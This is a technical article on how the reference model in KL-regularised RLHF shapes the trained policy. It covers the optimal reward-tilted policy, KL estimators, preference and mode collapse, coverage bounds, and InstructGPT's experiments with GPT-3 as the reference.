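# Choosing the reference model in KL-regularised reinforcement learning from human feedback

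## What the reference model is and how the KL penalty uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Because the reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, this last step can move the language model far from ordinary language. Most implementations therefore subtract from the score a KL penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, which is a language model whose weights stay fixed. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model with which the reinforcement learning began, but the mathematics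 allows other choices, and these can produce a different trained model even when the reward stays the same.

### The pipeline and its objective

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. First, developers take a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and train it further on examples of good responses. This supervised fine-tuning produces the SFT model. Next, they sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask people which response in each pair is better, and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The fit commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. A reward gap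 of 1 then means that people prefer the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gaps.

In the last phase a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy π, the language model that will eventually go into use, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref).

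The expectation is over prompts and responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. π_ref is the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each unit of divergence.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty rewards variety, which deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model saw in training. The second reason assumes that the reference model's outputs resemble the reward model's training data, which is often true but need not be.

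### Computing the penalty from log-probabilities

Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible response. But it is an average over the policy's own responses,

KL(π, π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π,

and an average can be estimated from samples. Both models produce text one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The training program lets the policy write a response, runs both networks over the finished text, reads off the log-probability that each assigns to every token, and adds up the differences. The reference never generates anything here. It only scores what the policy wrote.

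Suppose the policy gave a sampled token probability 0.6 and the reference gave it 0.3. That token adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the estimate. A token with probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the reference subtracts the same amount. A single response can therefore have a negative penalty, although the true average can't be negative. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the penalty token by token with β = 0.02 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. With that β, the 0.69 nats would reduce the reward by about 0.014.

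Because the samples come from the policy, this is the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), averages over the reference's samples instead. If a policy keeps half of the reference's probability mass, in the same proportions, and drops the other half, its reverse KL is only log 2, but its forward KL is infinite because the reference sometimes produces responses that the policy never would. The reverse KL is infinite when the policy produces something to which the reference gives probability zero. An RLHF policy can therefore stop producing many of the reference's responses with a moderate penalty, but it is penalised heavily for responses that the reference makes very unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from the training data to the model.

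The simple log-ratio estimate, K1, is correct on average, but Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Comedy of Estimators* that its effect depends on whether it goes in the reward or the loss. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, gives the right gradient on average. Putting it directly into the loss and differentiating it gives an average gradient of exactly zero. This is because the reference's weights are fixed, so its term drops out of the derivative, and the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own samples is always zero. Whatever the value of β, the penalty then adds only noise and doesn't move the policy toward the reference on average. When Shah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with K1 in the loss, training became unstable at every β they tried except 0.1.

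GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm popular for reasoning models, usually puts a different estimate, K3, into the loss. For each token, K3 equals ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample than K1. But its gradient in the loss has the same average as −ρ ∇ log π, and weighting the policy's tokens by ρ is equivalent, on average, to drawing them from the reference. Training therefore follows the gradient of a token-by-token forward KL, on text that the policy has begun. Forward and reverse KL nearly agree while the policy is close to the reference and differ more as it moves away. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, K3 in the loss trained stably, but K1 in the reward produced better models, both on the training task and on unfamiliar ones. The phrase "a KL penalty to the reference"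 in a paper may refer to any of these set-ups.

### The policy that the objective favours

For the intended objective, with the reverse KL, the best possible policy has an exact formula. The derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, takes a few lines. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise:

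E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, which leaves π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π, π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends on the reference, the reward and β but not on the policy, so training can change only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π*, so π* is the optimum. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

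Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the optimum for two references, A and B, which differ in the probabilities they assign to the responses with rewards 1 and 2.

| Response | Reward | Reference A | Optimum from A, β = 1 | Optimum from A, β = 0.5 | Reference B | Optimum from B, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
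| Fair | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.299 | 0.75 |
| Best | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which turn reference A's probabilities into 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The optimum still gives the poor response a probability of 0.40 because the KL penalty for always giving the best response would outweigh the extra reward. That policy would have a divergence of log 20, about 3.0 nats, and would score 2 − 3.0 = −1.0. Reference A itself has no divergence and scores 0.35, while the optimum scores 0.56. Halving β squares the multipliers and raises the best response's probability to 0.52.

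Reference B has the same rewards and the same β of 0.5, yet the best response ends with a probability of about 0.02. The tilt multiplies its probability by 55, as it does for A, but that probability starts at only 0.001. A smaller β would help. For the best response to get half of the probability, β must be about 0.51 with A and about 0.18 with B. However, a smaller β weakens the constraint on every response, including any that the reward model overrates.

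The formula describes the policy that perfect optimisation would produce, but real training may stop short of it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tested for such a gap using a small model and a known reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β), then compared its reward with that of trained policies at the same KL divergence from the reference. A significant gap remained after two million training episodes, though longer training largely closed it.

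### Three roles that one SFT model often fills

In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, a single supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model supplied the policy's starting weights, served as the reference model for the KL penalty, and generated many of the first summaries that people compared. These three roles affect training in different ways, which the label "the SFT model" can obscure.

The formula for π* includes the penalty target as π_ref and depends on the source of the compared responses through r, since that source determines where the reward model has data. The starting weights do not appear in the formula, but they matter because training is finite and they determine which responses the policy samples early on, and so which ones the algorithm has a chance to reinforce. When the starting network is also the penalty target, the penalty is zero at the first step and grows from there.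 When they differ, the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference from the first step. If a developer changes the reference but keeps the old reward model, the penalty may hold the policy close to text for which nobody collected comparisons. The argument that the penalty keeps the reward model reliable is then much weaker.

Even InstructGPT used different models for its supervised baseline, its KL penalty and its comparison data. The supervised baseline that Ouyang and colleagues evaluated was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (passes through the data). The policy started from a separate model, fine-tuned for 2 epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and the KL penalty used this same model as its reference. The responses that labelers compared came mostly from supervised policies, and some from policies already trained with PPO.

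Experiments that change several roles together are hard to interpret. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers from a pretrained model and from a supervised one. Those from the pretrained model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time, while those from the supervised model did so 6% and 30% of the time. In their method the starting network is also the penalty target, so the comparison cannot show which role produced the difference. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a study of retraining the reward model as the policy changes, uses a cleaner design. One of its controls kept the initial reward model and changed only the penalty target, from the first policy to that of the previous round. Another reset the optimiser and the value function (the network that predicts future reward)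 but left the reward and the penalty unchanged.

### The reference is not PPO's previous policy

PPO, the algorithm in most of this early work, makes a second comparison between models, which readers often confuse with the comparison to the reference model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to reuse each batch of samples for several updates without moving the policy too far at once. The algorithm divides the current policy's probability for each sampled action by the probability under the old policy, which collected the batch. Once this ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that would improve the objective, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. After each batch, the updated policy becomes the old policy for the next one.

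Clipping therefore limits how much the policy changes in each step, while the reference penalty limits how far it moves from the reference model overall. Ten steps that each raise a token's probability by 20% can all stay within the clipping range, yet together they multiply that probability by about 6. InstructGPT's training used both methods. It ran 256,000 episodes in batches of 512, which makes about 500 iterations, so the old policy changed about 500 times while the reference stayed fixed.

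The terms are also easy to confuse because Schulman and colleagues tested a version of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty, and that penalty too measures distance from the previous policy. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that the clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The two gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. Clipping can therefore fairly be called a kind of KL penalty, but it penalises distance from the previous policy, not from the reference.

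### Where the penalty came from

The idea of a fixed, data-trained reference is older than RLHF for language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent neural networks to write melodies and to generate descriptions of drug-like molecules. Rules of music theory supplied a reward for the melodies, but nobody believed that the rules captured everything that makes a tune pleasant. The method therefore kept a frozen copy, p, of the network trained on real melodies, and maximised E[r]/c − KL(π, p), where c corresponds to β. The policy π started from the same pretrained weights.

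Jaques and colleagues took this objective from KL control, a branch of the theory of controlling random processes, and mainly changed the reference. Two earlier methods, Ψ-learning and G-learning, had measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy and from a uniform distribution over actions, respectively. Jaques and colleagues also tried adding only log p to the reward, but the best policy under that reward is deterministic and always picks the highest-valued next note. The KL penalty contains the same log p term plus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, which preserves variety.

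Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to pretrained language models and to rewards learned from human comparisons, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In their story-continuation experiments, the reference model helped define the task, because people judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vividly descriptive and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. A bug once flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the model from optimising for the worst ratings. Because the labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model soon wrote nothing else.

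The same paper introduced a way to set β automatically. Runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, so for some experiments the authors chose a target divergence and let β adjust:

e_t = clip((KL(π_t, π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 9 nats, β falls by 1%. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. The summarisation experiments used a fixed β instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

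A KL target of this kind makes runs comparable only when they share a reference model. A policy ten nats from a pretrained model may have little in common with one ten nats from an SFT model. The controller is now largely out of use. According to Lambert, practitioners have returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, use no KL term.

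## What the trained model inherits from its reference

### The odds rule

The optimal policy π*, the reward-tilted reference, contains a sum Z(x) over every possible response, so nobody can compute its probabilities directly for real text. Ratios are easier. Dividing the formula for a response a by the formula for a response b to the same prompt cancels Z(x) and leaves

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

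Ideal training multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and β. In logarithms, it adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference's log-odds (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*).

Suppose the reference makes b 100 times as likely as a. The optimal policy makes them equally likely when a's reward exceeds b's by β ln 100, which is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a to b about 61% of the time when the gap is 0.46, and 99% of the time when it is 4.6. A mild human preference can therefore undo a strong tendency of the reference at β = 0.1, but the preference must be nearly unanimous at β = 1. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation where the better of two good responses had a reward of 1 and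 a reference log-probability of −5.95, against 0.75 and −4.05 for the other. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the optimal policy favoured the response with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10.

When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the optimum keeps the reference's odds between them exactly, and changing β can't shift those odds toward the rarer response. This case is common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0.

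If the reference gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, however high the reward. Exact zeros are rare, because language models give every token some positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that when the reference gives every response a non-zero probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse onto a few outputs. That conclusion holds only in a very weak sense. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, which in practice will never be sampled.

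The results above assume a reverse-KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, which is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than every reward. Responses with equal rewards still keep the relative odds they had under the reference. However, the trained model can now give probability to responses that have none under the reference, because the forward KL does not penalise this.

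### The reference as a Bayesian prior

The odds rule has the same form as Bayes' theorem, in which the odds after seeing some evidence equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If we draw a response from the reference and then learn that it was a good one, where the chance of learning this is proportional to exp(r/β), the distribution of the response becomes π*. Training minimises the policy's divergence from π*, so it is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a distribution that is too hard to compute.

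This adds no new mathematics, but it justifies the penalty without relying on flaws in the reward model. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human wishes perfectly and the algorithm had explored every possible text. They want a model that still spreads probability over many responses, partly because that spread carries information about the model's uncertainty.

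The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. The reference, the reward and β define the target, π*. PPO is one way to approximate it, and drawing many samples from the reference and discarding the bad ones is another. If a trained model performs poorly, either the target was wrong or training didn't get close enough to it, and these problems need different fixes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, proves that the Bayesian reading also holds for an agent's whole trajectory.

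The coefficient β sets how far the evidence can move the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a weak penalty to treating the observation as absolute truth and a strong one to a modest update. But calling the reference's probabilities a prior does not make them reasonable beliefs about what people want. They describe what text is likely given the reference's training data, including its faults. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β. Their view also doesn't explain why the reward in some RLHF runs rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

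### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty distorts human preferences even when the reward model has learned them perfectly. They want the model's answers to match the distribution of those preferences, which they call preference matching. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model asked for a drink should suggest coffee in 70% of the cases where it suggests one of the two. This is a sensible aim for questions on which people differ, but not for arithmetic, where a minority answer is usually a mistake. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know how customers divide.

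At β = 1, the factor exp(r(a) − r(b)) equals the human odds, so the optimum matches preferences only if the reference gives both responses the same probability. Suppose people prefer coffee to tea by 70 to 30, but the reference gives tea a probability of 90%. The optimum's odds for coffee are then 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. As the reference's probability for one response approaches 0 or 1, so does the optimum's, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They show that replacing the KL with another f-divergence (a family of measures that includes the KL) does not help, because the reference's probabilities remain as a factor.

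A β below 1 distorts human preferences even when the reference gives both options equal probability. It raises the human odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 a 70–30 preference becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1. In the coffee example, a reference that gives tea nine times the probability of coffee would only reduce this to about 530 to 1. At the small coefficients usual in RLHF, the loss of minority preferences therefore depends more on β than on the reference, unless the reference is extremely lopsided.

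Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsidedness in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled pairs of responses and computed what share of each pair's total probability went to the first one. Under the reference these shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. They suspect that response length is responsible, since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If so, the finding is weak evidence of lopsidedness between opinions. If every token has probability 0.5, a response twenty tokens longer than another is about a million times less likely, even if both recommend tea. A better test would add up the probability of all the responses that express each view. The odds rule works for such groups too, provided every response in a group has the same reward.

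The proposed remedy first removes the reference and rewards the policy's entropy instead, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference at β = 1. On OPT-1.3B this ruined the text: perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary penalty. A second version uses the entropy term only where the reference's probability is above a threshold and keeps the KL penalty elsewhere. It reduced the mismatch between the policy's and the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and by 41% on OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. On Llama-2-7B at β = 0.1, the best improvement was 13%.

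On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the ordinary KL-trained policy in these runs barely moved from its reference, with a reported divergence of only 0.01, so most of the mismatch was probably there before training. The KL-trained models also had higher entropy than the preference-matching ones in every setting, so the ordinary penalty did not make them less varied than the alternative.

### Whether the objective itself destroys diversity

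GX-Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title, that KL-regularised training is designed to collapse onto a single kind of answer. Their argument combines two consequences of the odds rule. If good responses differ slightly in reward, a small β gives nearly all the probability to the best one. If a rare correct answer and a common one have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference. The first effect comes from β. The second comes from the reference, and it explains why training fails to add variety, but cannot by itself explain why a model loses variety that the reference had.

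Their cleanest language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and several random seeds, every run but one ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the base model's odds between the two numbers at every β. Any run that settled on 2, the less likely number, therefore missed the optimum. Something in the optimisation must have contributed to this, perhaps random drift that a weak penalty failed to correct.

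The reference probably contributed as well. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method called MARA, which picks a good response z that is likely under the reference and gives every other good response y a reward of

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the odds rule cancels the reference's odds, so the new target gives all good responses the same probability. With the same range of β, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. A run that begins with few 2s can easily lose them by chance, but MARA's target pushes it back towards an even split. The gain was smaller on a broader task, training Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts. MARA produced 4.1 distinct kinds of answer on average, or 4.6 with a forward KL, compared with 4.0 for both GRPO and the untrained model.

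Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, also thinks the ideal target does not cause collapse. With rewards of 0 and 1, π* approaches the filtered model as β falls to zero, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its right answers unchanged. Dymetman attributes collapse to the limits of the network. A language model can easily memorise one correct sequence, but reproducing the exact mix of all correct ones is much harder. When β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs a gain in closeness to the reference, so training moves towards whatever almost always correct policy the network can represent.

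Dymetman illustrated this with three-token sequences over three symbols, counting a sequence as correct if its first and last symbols matched. The policy chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise did not cause this. Large transformers are far less restricted than this toy policy, and Dymetman presents the conclusion as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

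The same analysis shows why a β tuned for one reference may not suit another. If a fraction A of the reference's answers is correct, the optimum will be correct with probability μ when

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − A)/A).

For a target accuracy of 90%, β must be about 0.23 when the reference is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 when it is right half the time. A reference that already scores 90% needs no training. An experiment that swaps references at a fixed β therefore also changes the target accuracy.

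*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* places the pressure towards collapse in the maximisation of expected reward itself, and argues that weak regularisation is an incomplete explanation. On that account the penalty opposes the collapse and the reference decides what it can save. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small Qwen model, with the initial policy as reference. It compared the penalty with replay, which keeps rehearsing correct solutions found earlier in training. The results at β = 0.3 depended heavily on the task:

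| Task | Method | Diversity score | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.93 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.56 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.10 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.04 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the initial policy had a diversity score of 0.91, so the penalty preserved variety that was already there. On MathIR, the penalty preserved little variety and eliminated most of the correct answers. A theoretical study, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), suggests why the results differ. It finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. The penalty is worthwhile when the base model is already capable, but staying close to a weak one can hinder learning.

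### Coverage and the amount of data needed

Learning theory measures the fit between a policy and its reference with a coverage coefficient,

C = max π(y)/π_ref(y),

where the maximum runs over all responses. If C is 100, the policy makes no response more than 100 times as likely as the reference does. Like the reverse KL, it stays low when a policy drops many of the reference's responses: dropping half and doubling the rest gives C = 2. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) relies on this when it uses samples from the base model to study a trained one. RLVR tends to narrow the model's range, so the base model's samples should still cover what the trained model produces.

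To see why C enters bounds on the amount of data, suppose that developers fit a reward model r̂ to responses drawn from the reference, and that its average squared error on such responses is ε². The policy will be trained on its own responses, where the average squared error is

E_π[(r̂ − r)²] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)(r̂ − r)²] ≤ C ε².

A small squared error on the reference's text can be C times as large on the policy's. To guarantee the same accuracy on the policy's text, ε² must therefore be C times smaller. This takes about C times as many comparisons, because squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to their number.

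The argument requires the comparisons to come from the reference. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, attributes a loss found in earlier work to a mismatch between the distribution that generated the preference data and the reference used for the penalty. The earlier work had found that when users disagree, RLHF's average benefit to them can fall short of the best possible by a factor that grows exponentially with the temperature parameter of the Bradley–Terry model.

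A bound that holds for every policy needs global coverage, which is unrealistic for text. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. At least one of them has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ or less under the reference, and a policy that always wrote that sequence would have a C of at least 10⁴⁵⁰. The KL penalty rules out such policies. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum must do at least as well on the full objective as the reference, so its divergence from the reference is at most R/β. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this to prove a guarantee for RLHF that needs only local coverage, meaning a bound on C for policies within a given divergence of the reference (a KL ball). Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling from the policy, can produce policies outside this ball and need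 global coverage.

Local coverage is still an assumption, because a small divergence doesn't guarantee a small C. A policy that gives 1% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of one in a billion has a C of ten million, yet its divergence can be as low as 0.15 nats. The exact optimum has a direct bound, because π*/π_ref = exp(r/β)/Z can't exceed exp(R/β). With R = 1, this bound is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be useful.

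*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that the number of samples needed to come within a small ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε, where earlier analyses had given 1/ε². The rate improves because the KL penalty makes the objective curve downwards around its optimum, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the error's square. The paper also shows that with two-stage sampling, first from the reference and then from an improved policy, the coverage coefficient adds to the number of samples needed instead of multiplying it. Poor coverage then adds a fixed number of samples, however small ε is, though that number may still be enormous.

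### Coverage as a limit on exploration

These bounds concern how well the reward is known. In RLVR the reward is known exactly, but coverage still matters because the policy can learn only from responses it samples. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded them only if the whole quotation appeared. They varied coverage by first giving some models supervised training that made the quotation more likely.

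| Model | Before RL | After RL | Before RL, with prior training on the quotation | After RL, with prior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest model failed completely when it never produced the quotation, and the smallest succeeded once it started at 8%. In each run the same model supplied both the starting weights and the reference, so the experiment does not separate their effects, but the odds rule helps to do so. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which would take Qwen3-1.7B from 0.48% to 99%. A penalty of that strength could not explain why it stopped at 10%. The starting policy is the more likely cause, because a model that produces the quotation once in 200 attempts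 seldom gives training anything to reinforce.

A more informative reward can overcome this. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text close to the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8%. They repeated the comparison on one problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised its success rate to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. The model combined steps it could already perform into solutions it had rarely completed. This is evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only select among answers the base model already gives reasonably often, though it comes from a single problem with a reward designed for it.

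Partial credit also had limits. When the researchers first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, it never solved the problem under either reward. With partial credit, its average reward still rose to about 0.6, the most that the intermediate steps could earn. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) addresses the bottleneck by changing how responses are sampled, using the model's internal representations to seek out novel and diverse responses instead of relying on random sampling.

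## Choosing one frozen model

A developer who keeps the same reference throughout training usually chooses the SFT model. The pretrained model it was fine-tuned from is an alternative, since it has learned from far more kinds of text. Another is a distilled model, a small network trained to imitate a larger one, which takes less compute to run but tends to cover a narrower range of text.

### Why the SFT model became the default

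*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual justification. The SFT model is fluent, follows instructions and already spreads its probability over reasonable responses. A pretrained model is also fluent, but it often continues a request instead of answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. A penalty measured from GPT-3 would favour such continuations.

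At a small β this should matter less. Even if GPT-3 were 1,000 times as likely to write a list of requests as an actual story, a reward advantage of 0.14 for the story would offset that at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, by the odds rule. But the reward model may not score such lists reliably, because it learns from comparisons between responses, and an SFT model seldom responds with one.

The better reason for the default is probably that the reward model was trained on text like the SFT model's. The standard pipeline, as described in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), also initialises the reward model from the SFT model, but that seems to matter little. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their final reward model from a GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language benchmarks, and found similar results with plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

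The SFT model is also a convenient reference. It already exists, it splits text into the same tokens as the policy, which a token-by-token comparison requires, and it lets the penalty start at zero. If the reference were the pretrained model instead, and the log-probabilities of the SFT model's responses were on average 20 nats lower under the pretrained model than under the SFT model, a β of 0.02 would lower the average reward by 0.4 at the first step.

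Some theoretical papers describe the reference differently. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), for example, says the penalty keeps the policy close to the pretrained model, to prevent reward hacking and maintain linguistic competence. The SFT model suits the first aim, but the pretrained model is the natural standard for abilities that later training might damage, such as linguistic competence.

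### Measuring the penalty from pretrained GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tried the pretrained model as the reference to protect such abilities, because PPO training had made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. The table gives scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, which test question answering about a passage, and on French-to-English translation. Each prompt included a few solved examples.

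| Benchmark | Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 1.3 billion | 58.9 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| SQuADv2 | 175 billion | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 1.3 billion | 25.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| DROP | 175 billion | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 1.3 billion | 31.4 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| French to English | 175 billion | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

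The SFT scores show why a pretrained reference might help. At 1.3 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the SQuADv2 score by 12 points, and a penalty that keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model does not push it to recover those points. GPT-3 has no such drop, because the drop is measured from its score. The actual reference may have lost fewer points than the table suggests, because it was fine-tuned for fewer epochs than this SFT baseline, with some pretraining data mixed in.

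The researchers used GPT-3 as the reference for the KL penalty when training the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and raised β as far as 2, which was 100 times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts fell significantly. Results were similar with the usual reference model.

This is surprising because the ideal policy approaches the reference as β grows, and at β = 2 a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by only 1.65. With GPT-3 as the reference, the ideal policy should therefore have been close to GPT-3 and shown little regression. Perhaps training ended before it could undo the supervised fine-tuning. Another probable factor is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, which here came from users of OpenAI's API, and only on responses that the policy writes. It doesn't directly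 compare them on a SQuAD passage with solved examples, and agreement with GPT-3 on users' requests may not carry over to that task.

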